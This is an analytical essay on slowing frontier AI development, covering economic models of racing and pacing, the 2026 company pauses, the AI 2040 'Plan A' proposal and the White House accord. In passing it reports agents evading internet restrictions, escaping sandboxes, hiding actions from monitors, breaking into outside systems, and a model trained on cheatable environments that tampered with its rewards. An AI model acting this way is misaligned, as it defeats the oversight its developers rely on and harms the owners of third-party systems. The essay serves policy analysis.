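The minimum changes little across these cases, but the learn-first plan is more fragile. It works only if lessons from the Automated Coder still protect much stronger systems. If half of that knowledge stops being useful, the plan needs safety research to be more productive than Gan assumes, and a regulator could not count on it.

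Better evidence about how productive safety research is would make the promises cheaper and easier to keep. A regulator who knew that the research was at least as productive as Gan assumes could choose the 4.1 percent plan over the 13 percent one.

The deadline is also an estimate. The AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American companies.

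## How much time a company or country can gain alone

The one-year limit in Gan's calculations is an estimate of how long the United States could slow down before China caught up. No country has tried such a slowdown. Companies have paused parts of their own work, and in 2026 those pauses lasted from 11 days to several weeks.

### Company pauses in 2026

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the July break-in at Hugging Face led the company to stop running its strongest models on any research job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked the jobs individually and restarted those it considered safe. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success) on the latest models it meant to release. On 18 August its largest planned reinforcement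 learning run was still on hold, while smaller runs continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on 28 August.

The September pause was shorter but covered more. An agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed training on 1 October.

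OpenAI used the 11 days to have teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. Some escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which the company then fixed. It found no easy way for agents to reach the internet without its monitors detecting them.

Outside reviewers have found other weaknesses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely when they may be misaligned. One flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

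Anthropic also paused part of its work after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise. By 31 August the outside tests and most of the reinforcement learning had resumed.

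In April, months before those incidents came to light, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. It was producing environments faster than it could check them, and some of them rewarded cheating. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments and reinstated those only once they were fixed. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

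One of Anthropic's experiments suggests why such a freeze might be worthwhile. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own rewards. The same model before this training and the released models did not behave as badly. The result supports removing flawed environments, but it is only indirect evidence about the freeze. Anthropic thinks that flaws it missed may have contributed to the incidents it later reported.

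Most of this work involved containing models, checking their training and monitoring what they do. Companies can fix a leaky test environment in days. But the alignment research that advocates of a slowdown want includes questions whose answers nobody knows how to score, and a pause of a few weeks leaves little time for those.

### Why a company cannot wait long

A company that stops for longer has to worry about its competitors. Anthropic once pledged to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It rolled back the pledge in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

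In August, while OpenAI was holding back training, Anthropic said its most capable models did not require a pause if people followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic called for "a lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing as soon as possible".

If two companies are equally capable and one pauses, the other pulls ahead almost at once. The company that pauses gets more time to make its own models safe, but other companies keep building more capable ones, and the next dangerous system may come from a company that took less care.

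### The American lead over China

A government can deal with competition at home by making all its companies slow down together. How much time this gains then depends on how quickly foreign companies catch up. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project put the American lead at only four to eight months, though it thinks China would need about a year to catch up after an American halt.

The United States could gain more time by slowing down alone than the length of its lead over China, because much of China's progress depends on American work. Chinese companies use algorithms discovered in the United States and distil American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. If American companies stopped improving their models, Chinese companies would have less and less to copy. The group concludes that a slowdown by the United States alone could buy "at most a year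 or so", whereas an international agreement could buy years or even decades.

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* puts this reasoning into a model. The follower makes progress through its own research and through diffusion, the progress it draws from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month:

follower's speed = *a* + *δ* × *G*

Here *a* is the speed of the follower's own research, *G* is the capability gap, and *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes in a month. The time the follower needs to catch up follows in three steps:

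1. Before the halt, the follower keeps pace with the leader, so it moves at *a* + *δG*₀, where *G*₀ is the gap at that point. The leader is therefore *G*₀/(*a* + *δG*₀) months ahead.
2. When the leader halts, the gap starts to shrink. Diffusion shrinks with it, so the follower slows down.
3. The gap closes after ln(1 + *u*)/*δ* months, where *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment of the halt.

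Suppose the leader halts with a six-month lead, and four fifths of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. The follower closes 41 percent of the gap in three months, 69 percent in six, 87 percent in nine and all of it in twelve. If none of its progress had come from diffusion, it would have kept its original speed and caught up in six months.

Gan also has a fuller version of the model, in which research speeds up as compute and capability grow. In it, a follower that is six months behind and takes 12 months to catch up must get 81 percent of its initial progress from diffusion. Gan took the six and 12 months from the AI Futures Project and solved for the 81 percent. The result therefore shows how much China would have to depend on American progress for the 12-month estimate to be right, but doesn't independently support that estimate.

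Nobody has measured that dependence. Comparing when American and Chinese models reached the same test scores can show the lag, but not how fast Chinese companies would go without American work to draw on. The table shows how much this dependence matters under Gan's simpler formula.

| Share of follower's progress from diffusion | Catch-up time, 4-month lead | Catch-up time, 6-month lead | Catch-up time, 8-month lead |
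|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 months | 6.0 months | 8.0 months |
| 25% | 4.6 months | 6.9 months | 9.2 months |
| 50% | 5.5 months | 8.3 months | 11.1 months |
| 75% | 7.4 months | 11.1 months | 14.8 months |
| 90% | 10.2 months | 15.4 months | 20.5 months |

Gaining a year alone is plausible across the whole range of leads, but a four-month lead is enough only if China gets 94 percent of its progress from diffusion. If the share were half, China would catch up in about five and a half months.

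The follower's compute matters too. In the fuller model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader, and gets nothing from diffusion, catches up in 4.4 months. It takes less than six months because the follower has more compute than the leader had when it made the same progress. The year therefore also depends on Chinese companies continuing to have much less compute than American ones.

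### Slowing down without stopping

The United States could also keep developing AI slowly. In Gan's model, the follower never overtakes a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research would at the same capability. That speed is about 13 percent of the leader's full speed, and reaching it takes less than 1 percent of the leader's compute because research speed rises with the square root of compute.

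At 0.85 percent of compute, the takeoff period lasts 47 months instead of 18, and China catches up just as the United States reaches top-expert AI. This gains 29 months, while a complete stop gains 12. At 0.5 percent, China overtakes the United States after about 20 months.

The extra time does little for safety in this case because Chinese companies keep racing. Gan assumes they learn about safety half as fast as American companies do at full speed. The chance of a catastrophe caused by either country is 80 percent if both race and still 72 percent if American companies use 0.85 percent of their compute for capability research. It falls to 41 percent if American companies use 5 percent for capability research and 25 percent for safety.

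A 12-month American pause works better if companies move their capability-research compute into safety. The chance of catastrophe is then 29 percent, compared with 15 percent when Gan considers American development alone. Some pacing rules that looked useful for one country increase the total risk. With China racing, capping monthly risk raises the total from 80 to 97 percent, and allowing only older models in AI research raises it to 87 percent. Both rules slow American companies late in the takeoff period, when China can catch up and its systems are already very dangerous.

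All these figures assume that the danger from both countries ends once either reaches top-expert AI, for example because it uses that AI to defend against the other's. If each country must instead get through the dangerous period itself, much of the benefit of slowing down can disappear. Dropping the assumption raises the chance of catastrophe from 7 to 79 percent even when both countries pause for 24 months. Someone who doubts that American AI could protect the world from a misaligned Chinese system has reason to expect little from a slowdown by the United States alone.

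### Gaining time through security

The AI Futures Project argues that American companies could widen their lead if they used a slowdown to make their work harder to copy or steal. Gan estimates the effect by changing one input at a time. Halving the rate of diffusion lengthens China's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and if the United States pauses for as long as it can without losing its lead, the chance of catastrophe falls from 29 to 18 percent. Cutting the speed of China's own research by a quarter, as limits on chip sales might do, adds 1.5 months and lowers the chance to 24 percent. Gan does not consider the cost or feasibility of either measure.

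Which measure works better depends on the same unknown diffusion share. With a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, a 10 percent cut in either diffusion or China's own research adds about 0.6 months. With the same catch-up time, the diffusion cut adds about twice as much as the research cut if the lead is four months, and about half as much if the lead is eight months.

The model may understate the value of security because it treats diffusion as gradual. Someone who stole a finished AI model's weights could close most of the gap in a day. Anthropic's April effort included removing accounts with standing access to weights and blocking outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. Most of the teams involved had met their targets by early summer. So companies can make real progress on security in a few months, even if they remain far from secure against a determined state.

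Preventing theft of models would not stop distillation, since Chinese companies could keep training on the outputs of any model that American companies sell. A slowdown would limit distillation because the models on sale would stop improving.

### What acting alone is worth

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research relates the risk of an AI takeover to political will in *Plans A, B, C, and D for Misalignment Risk* (2025). Plan D is roughly today's world, where perhaps ten people in each company are trying to implement safety measures. Plan A is a strong, enforced international agreement and a slowdown (the AI Futures Project's proposal is also called Plan A). According to *The current bottleneck is political will*, Greenblatt tentatively puts this risk at about 45 percent under Plan D and 7 percent under Plan A.

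A slowdown by the United States alone would require much more political will than Plan D but gain less time than Plan A. It is hard to say how much of the 38-point difference a U.S. slowdown could close, because people would also be trying much harder to make AI safe under Plan A. The AI Futures Project expects a substantial reduction in risk if the United States uses its year wisely.

The group also thinks that slowing down alone could lead to an agreement. China might follow because it wants AI development to be safe too, and American regulators would gain experience useful for running an international system later. If China kept racing, the United States could speed up again before losing its lead.

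That last option requires the United States to notice in time how close China is. If it took two months to recognise that Chinese companies were catching up and another month to restart American development, a 12-month catch-up time would allow a pause of only about nine months. With a 5.5-month catch-up time, the same delays would leave two and a half months.

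## A detailed plan: a US-China deal with a pause from 2035 to 2040

A country that slows down alone has to speed up again before its rivals catch up. An agreement with those rivals could remove that deadline. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a detailed proposal for such an agreement, written as a year-by-year story. The United States and China make a deal in 2029, let AI improve until it matches top human experts in about 2035, pause for five years, and allow superintelligence in 2040. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal.

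The group calls this Plan A and describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but is not a listed author, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that American leaders in the story make only good decisions, while every other country follows its own interests, even if that means trying to thwart the United States. The story can help a reader judge whether the deal would work if an American president wanted it, but it is not evidence that a president will want it. Rodriguez and Cox report that the group puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 percent.

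### From the deal to the restart

AI becomes the central issue of the 2028 American election, and the president offers China a deal. For about six months of 2029, the two countries ban AI research that needs a lot of compute.

Longer-term control depends on knowing where the chips are. Only a few companies design AI chips and few factories can make them, so the two governments order these companies and factories to supply only licensed customers, and both send inspectors to check. Most of the chips already sold are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records show where many of the others are. Alexander reports that the group expects to find 98.5 percent of the chips already sold.

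The governments then move the chips to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect, with devices that monitor what the chips are doing. Alexander thinks the devices would take one or two years to develop. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that the first ones would cost a few billion dollars, and that monitoring would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of a new data centre. Friedman is less confident in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, noting that the project's own assessment lists much of the core work, including physical inspection and large-scale monitoring, as not started or not on track. The story goes from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years.

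Some of the licensed data centres only run approved models for customers. Companies may train models and run experiments only in research centres, where American and Chinese monitors log what they do. Nobody may look at the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Almost everything else, including the code and the models' written reasoning, is available to anyone who asks. The public can also buy compute in the research centres and experiment on the newest models.

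To make weights hard to steal, the centres send out no more than about one megabyte of data a second. At that rate, sending out a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take 12 days. But the centres also publish a copy of everything they send, so a thief would have to hide the weights in ordinary traffic. If the thief could use 1 percent of the traffic without anyone noticing, the theft would take more than three years.

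From about 2030, companies build stronger models under a capability ceiling that both governments raise at the same rate. Each government regulates its own companies and can see what the other country's companies are doing. AI advances more slowly than it could, but economic growth still reaches about 85 percent a year by 2032–33, and by 2036–37 only 8 percent of Americans have paid jobs.

The ceiling on AI capabilities stops rising when AI reaches the level of top experts. The systems then work on alignment under strong controls, in data centres designed to hold them even if they try to escape. Researchers deliberately build some misaligned systems to see what such systems would try. If a system escapes or comes close, people are prepared to bargain with it.

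In 2040, once people are very confident that the AI systems are aligned, they give the systems the final say over a few things, such as whether anyone can launch nuclear weapons. Human governments continue to make policy. The systems begin building superintelligence soon afterwards, though Alexander says this timing is mainly for the story and that the systems could take until 2100 if they needed to. The plan allows the pause to continue past 2040 if alignment is still unsolved. The group would prefer not to wait much longer than necessary, because it expects any agreement to weaken with time.

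### More chips and fewer new methods

Companies can improve AI by using more compute or by finding better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same compute. Plan A would let compute grow but hold back algorithmic progress, because inspectors can count and guard chips but a researcher can memorise an algorithm and take it anywhere. If most progress came from algorithms, a secret project could use most of it without doing the research itself.

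Extra compute would also make it easier for developers to use safer but less efficient methods, such as readable reasoning. But more chips would mean a faster race if the deal collapsed, so the group also wants a way to destroy the new data centres in that event.

Regulators would slow algorithmic progress by banning algorithms they consider dangerous, and a requirement to publish research would give companies less reason to look for new ones. Today a company can keep a better method secret and use it to sell a better product, but under Plan A its competitors would see the method at once. Companies would also have less reason to develop models with unreadable reasoning, because they could see whether any competitor was doing so.

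Publication might not reduce the incentive this much. A company could still profit from being first, and scientists often like to publish. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant reports that a co-author found this objection compelling and agreed that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

### Why the research would be public

The group compared three levels of secrecy for research while development continues. The first would make nearly all of it public. The second would put researchers and auditors inside a secure site and release only redacted reports, but people could still come and go. The third, the most secretive, would keep them inside with almost no contact with the outside world.

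The table gives rough estimates of what would leak to a secret project under each option. The group estimated the figures for algorithms, and one co-author estimated the rest.

| Option | Progress in algorithms and data that leaks | Progress from training compute that leaks | Total progress a secret project could use | Safety-relevant information that outsiders get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public research | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
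| Redacted reports | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Sealed site | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

Progress from training compute leaks when someone steals a model's weights. The totals assume that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data and half from training compute. If research is public, 67 percent of the first half and 10 percent of the second leak, for a total of 38.5 percent. The total would be 24 percent if algorithms and data accounted for only a quarter of progress, and 53 percent if they accounted for three quarters. Publishing research is therefore much less risky if regulators succeed in holding algorithms back. The group says it has no expertise in security and would like specialists to make their own estimates.

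It accepts the larger leak on the grounds that bad regulation is a bigger concern than secret projects. Under Plan A, governments have to decide how high to set the ceiling, which algorithms to ban and whether a company's evidence of safety is good enough. If the research stayed secret, the experts who knew most about it would work for the companies being regulated. Public research would let academics and rival companies check those companies' claims, and let many more people do alignment research with the latest models. It would also make it harder for a company or government to train a model to be secretly loyal to it.

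Without this openness, auditors face restrictions like those METR faced when working on its risk report. In Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice*, a METR researcher who worked on the report says the team had to justify each question in advance by its relevance to misalignment and could not ask companies to describe their training process in detail. Companies could redact their answers, and for months only a small group within METR could discuss all of the information. When more people saw it, they raised many points the group had not considered.

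Publication would also weaken the incentive to do safety research, since competitors could use the results for free. The group suggests large subsidies or letting a company that invents a safety method deploy more capable models for a limited time. Companies might also avoid experiments that could make their models look bad in public.

### How well the authors expect it to go

One co-author put the chance of a great future at 95 percent under Plan A, 50 percent under a crude slowdown and 20 percent with no slowdown. The Plan A figure is a personal estimate that assumes the plan is well run, so it leaves out much of what could go wrong. Another co-author thinks an international slowdown has about an even chance of breaking down or seriously weakening within ten years. On these estimates, if a failed deal left the world no better off than no slowdown, the overall chance of a great future would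 be about 58 percent. It could be lower, because the extra chips built under the deal might make the race that followed more dangerous.

Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even if the world adopts Plan A. That leaves at most an 85 percent chance of a great future, so either he is less optimistic than his co-author or his estimate includes cases where governments carry out the plan badly. He compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives, but thinks the alternatives are worse.

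### What each country would give up

Friedman's main objection is that Plan A wins China over with the concessions Washington is least likely to make. China would get access to American algorithms, time for its companies to catch up, and a place near the frontier. But Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Verification cannot solve this problem, because it shows whether a country is complying with a deal but does not make the deal more attractive.

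The METR researcher likes the idea of public research but agrees that it would require very large sacrifices. The United States would have to force its most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets and would lose much of its lead over China. The researcher expects that governments will probably have to settle for a more limited arrangement based on outside auditors. The AI Futures Project also expects the leading companies and much of the executive branch to oppose full publication.

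Kokotajlo argues that the United States might still accept because AI threatens the country that has it far more than nuclear weapons do. A country's own warheads are extremely unlikely to go off by accident, and a president could not easily use them to become a dictator. He thinks that under current conditions, AI systems would more likely than not turn on their makers, and that whoever controlled a superintelligence could use it to end American democracy. He also points out that the United States and the Soviet Union worked closely together during the Second World War, even though they had recently been near-enemies and the Soviets were spying on the American atomic bomb project.

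This is a good answer for a president who shares his view of the danger. A president who thought there was a 2 percent chance of AI turning on its makers would have much less reason to give up the lead. The deal therefore depends on American leaders becoming more worried about AI itself than about China. Friedman objects that a story meant to test a policy cannot assume the political change that the policy requires.

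China may not want the deal either. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that China already leads in batteries, electricity and industrial robots, and may not believe that being about eight months behind in AI will lead to its downfall. In reply, Kokotajlo agreed that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up, but said the United States would then have more. If fear of losing the race were the only motive, each country would lose interest in a deal as it pulled ahead. A deal is more likely if both fear losing control of AI, or if neither is sure who is winning.

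### How the countries would settle disagreements

The same essay objects that Plan A lacks a procedure for settling disputes. In the story, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 with a method that would let AI learn new skills on the job. Chinese regulators are willing to allow it, but American regulators want to ban it because tests done before a model's release would no longer show what it could do afterwards. The American president calls Xi Jinping, and after threats and shouting, Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

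The essay argues that international agreements normally contain rules that make such confrontations less necessary. Governments would hesitate to let a rival destroy their most valuable data centres if lesser disputes could be resolved only through another argument between presidents. Kokotajlo replied that he and his co-authors had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better procedure. He thinks openness and case-by-case bargaining would still be much better than the present situation. That may be true, but over a decade governments would need to settle many such disputes well, and the story gives no reason to expect that they would.

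Privacy is another concern, since nearly all use of AI would take place in monitored data centres. The plan would let some of it go unrecorded, but the essay points out that it includes no mechanism to make governments respect this. Kokotajlo replied that the plan would still work with far more unrecorded use, and that every other proposal except an indefinite halt has worse surveillance risks.

### Open research and much better algorithms

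Public research would help anyone running a secret project. The group thinks the danger is small if such projects have few chips, and one member's median estimate is that a well-run Chinese project could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's compute. The group also thinks algorithms are extremely hard to keep secret, because people who leave a research site can remember them.

Some critics want to replace publication with mutual inspection. One proposed that Chinese officials work permanently in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones, with strict penalties for passing on what they learn. Another participant pointed out that both governments would still know any dangerous algorithm, and that they are the most able to run a large secret project. So the secrecy would do more to stop private groups than to stop either government from cheating.

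The critic who proposed mutual inspection was more worried that someone would find an algorithm so efficient that modest hardware could run a superhuman AI. Limits on large data centres would then offer little protection, and public research would spread the discovery. One of the plan's authors answered that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe, but was open to stricter rules given political support and a way to limit that harm. Another reader thought such a discovery was unlikely outside large projects, saying that about 90 percent of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of compute.

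If that figure is roughly right, limits on research compute also slow most algorithmic progress, and the remaining danger comes from the small share that needs little hardware. But the plan also relies on regulators to recognise dangerous methods before they spread, and another participant in the discussion doubts they can. In the critic's example, an Indian company publishes a method in too little detail for outsiders to see that it makes models more capable. By the time American officials have investigated, companies in several countries have copied it. The critic expects regulation to slow algorithmic progress by no more than a factor of two, and would rather dismantle the factories that make advanced chips because governments can control them more easily.

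A member of the group replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better. The member's main reservation was that 100,000 hidden chips could give a secret project a large advantage in a world that had destroyed most of its chips, whereas they would give it little advantage in a world full of AI.

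## Whether rival companies and governments would slow together

Plan A begins with a bargain between two presidents, but a slowdown could also begin among the companies themselves, since a disaster caused by one would ruin the others too. Two economic models from autumn 2026 examine how much restraint that shared danger can produce among companies that care only about profit.

### When companies would hold back on their own

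In Fudenberg and Koh's model, AI is dangerous only while the more advanced of two companies' systems is above a safety threshold. The threshold rises at a fraction *g* of the speed at which a racing company's system advances. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. Racing raises a company's own profits at a rate *α* and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate *β*, so both earn more if they advance together.

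Suppose two equally capable companies have just reached the threshold, and that going above it brings a constant hazard *λ*. They can stay at the threshold without risk, or race past it. Racing together makes their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), but they run the hazard every month. The outcome depends on how large the hazard is:

- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing guarantees a company more than pacing together would give it. No joint slowdown lasts.
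- If *λ* is between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and pacing are both stable. A company races if it expects its rival always to race, and paces if it expects its rival to do the same.
- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is stable and endless racing is not. A company with a lead would rather slow to the threshold for a while, even if its rival keeps racing.

In an example with invented numbers, racing raises a company's profits by 4 percent a month and lowers its rival's by 3 percent, the threshold rises a quarter as fast as capability does in a race, and companies discount future profits by 1.5 percent a month. The two limits are then 0.75 and 3 percent a month.

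| Monthly hazard above the threshold | What is stable if companies can see each other's models | Longest time a model can stay hidden before pacing breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Racing | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 0.8% | Racing or pacing | 1.8 months |
| 1% | Racing or pacing | 8.6 months |
| 2% | Racing or pacing | 47 months |
| 4% | Pacing | No limit |

The last column comes from a version of the model in which companies keep new AI systems secret for a fixed time before releasing them. A company that breaks a pact can race unseen for that long and build a lead before its rival can respond. With any secrecy, racing is also stable at every level of hazard. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance through embedded evaluators. This version probably understates the problem, because it assumes that a hidden system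 creates no danger until its release, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

Companies also have to stop early enough. In this example, at a hazard of 1 percent a month, two equally capable companies would pause to let safety catch up only if they had raced less than about four months past the threshold. Catching up from that point would take about 16 months. At six months past the threshold, they would keep racing. At a hazard of 2 percent a month, they would accept a pause of up to 43 months.

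The AI Futures Project's estimate of a 75 percent chance of catastrophe over 18 months works out to an average hazard of 7.7 percent a month, far above the upper limit in the example. Companies that believed it would have a selfish reason not to race. A 25 percent chance over the same period averages 1.6 percent a month, and at that level racing and pacing are both stable. The model assumes that companies agree on the hazard and know the threshold. Real companies do not agree on either, and one that thinks the danger is small will race even if its rivals are frightened.

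### Why one company's restraint does little

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts three competing companies into the takeoff model used earlier. Each chooses a fixed share of its compute to devote to capability research. A catastrophe caused by any of them destroys what all three stand to gain. Half of the industry's eventual value is a prize that the first company to reach top-expert AI is most likely to win. A company a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins it 55 percent of the time, compared with a third if all three are level.

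Gan asks how much an extra month of delay has to reduce the cumulative hazard before a company accepts it. If a common rule delayed all three companies, a reduction of 0.0025 would make up for receiving the profits a month later. A company deciding alone needs about 0.083, or 33 times as much. It counts only a third of the hazard its own research adds, which triples the 0.0025 to 0.0075, and the fear of losing the prize adds 0.075. A month's delay that removed 0.05 of hazard would therefore benefit the industry, but no company would take it alone.

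| Case | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One company slows to the common-rule share | 0.06% for that company, 35% for its rivals | Differs by company | 57% |
| Speed no longer helps to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule that maximises the companies' joint profits | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

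When one company almost stops, its rivals slow down somewhat, because they have less to fear from it and more to lose in a disaster. Even so, risk falls by only 27 percent as much as it would if the same limit bound everyone. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53 percent with two companies to 81 percent with four.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, is more hopeful about acting alone. He argued in August 2026 that the situation was already too dangerous to count as a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by defecting, and that if one company or person stops, it becomes easier for others to stop too. In Gan's model, rivals do slow down when one company does, but not by much. However, they choose their speeds only once, so they cannot slow down after seeing another company do so, or punish a company that breaks a pledge. Such responses sustain pacing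 in Fudenberg and Koh's model, so Gan's result is weak evidence against a pact whose members can watch each other.

Gan also set the strength of the contest so that companies facing a 75 percent risk would still spend half their compute on capability research. The model therefore shows how much the prize would have to matter if companies believed that figure, but not whether they believe it. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, a common rule lowers it to about 4 percent, and a single company needs only seven times as large a reduction in hazard as the industry does to accept another month of delay.

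Sharing research is another way to remove the incentive to race. If every company immediately published all its capability findings, nobody could get ahead, so speed would no longer help to win the prize. A company's extra research would also advance the whole industry's shared frontier, and would bring its own arrival date forward only a third as much as before, matching the third of the hazard it counts. Companies would then choose the same pace as under the common rule. In practice they would publish late and keep some findings private, which would restore part of the incentive, and foreign rivals would read what they published. Plan A's publication requirement relies on much the same reasoning but would include China.

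### The answers to the calls for pacing

The public record of 2026 fits the middle case in Fudenberg and Koh's model fairly well. Several leaders said they would slow down if others did, and few slowed much before that.

In August, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, demanding a pause. He quoted earlier promises by all three companies to stop or delay development if they could not control the danger. The companies did not agree to a general pause. But *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that after Amodei's essay of 12 September, all four of the largest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of an Axios article, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk,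 whose SpaceX owns xAI, also supported the direction. It mentions no such support from Zuckerberg or from Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the companies.

Supporting the general direction did not commit anyone to a particular speed. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, point out that the leading companies could slow down whenever they liked. Competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump stop them from doing so. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to go public, although OpenAI said it would not do so in 2026 while it worked on safety.

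Trump was clearly opposed. He first replied to the companies that a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs, according to Axios' *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (September 2026). Later that month he promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026). David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies write to keep small ones out. He argues that compliance costs are fixed, so a company with one family of models can absorb them, but businesses that build many small custom models cannot.

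Sacks' objection is a good reason to exempt small models from a rule on frontier development, and most pacing proposals in effect already do this by limiting the largest users of compute. It is a weaker argument against slowing those users. Safety advocates reply that small models that anyone can download and modify pose their own dangers, but that is an argument for a separate rule.

On 30 November, the day Amodei published his second essay and Altman proposed limiting superintelligence, Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said the same day that there was no way forward without regulation. Congress had passed no new law in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay.

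Anthropic slowed down slightly on its own when it delayed its next model by six weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security, and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its security by January. Smaller experiments continued, and Amodei expected them to make up some of the lost time. The company had raised $81.3 billion in a share sale eleven days before the announcement, so new shareholders did not prevent the delay. A delay long enough for a rival to take the lead would be a much harder test, and Amodei writes that only a law can make every company comply.

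### What the White House accord leaves out

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company promises internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models, a team to make sure those controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord allows that laws might follow but contains no penalties. It does not limit how fast companies develop AI or require them to publish what the auditors find. At the signing, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

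In Gan's model, if audits led every company to raise its safety research from 5 to 25 percent of compute, without a rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. Companies would offset part of this gain by moving more of their remaining compute into capability research, because a safer race is more attractive. With the same safety research and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4 percent.

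CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December, the accord's signatories agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month, and to set minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Their boards' committees will "aim" to meet by that date. Nobody has fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls must cover, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Semafor report.

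The same meeting may have produced something more useful for pacing, a regular place to discuss standards for auditors. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that the signatories will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The accord would shorten the period of secrecy that makes pacing unstable if the standards required auditors to tell the other companies how capable each company's unreleased models were, but not if auditors reported only to the company that hired them.

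### The talks between Washington and Beijing

After Trump and Xi Jinping met in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

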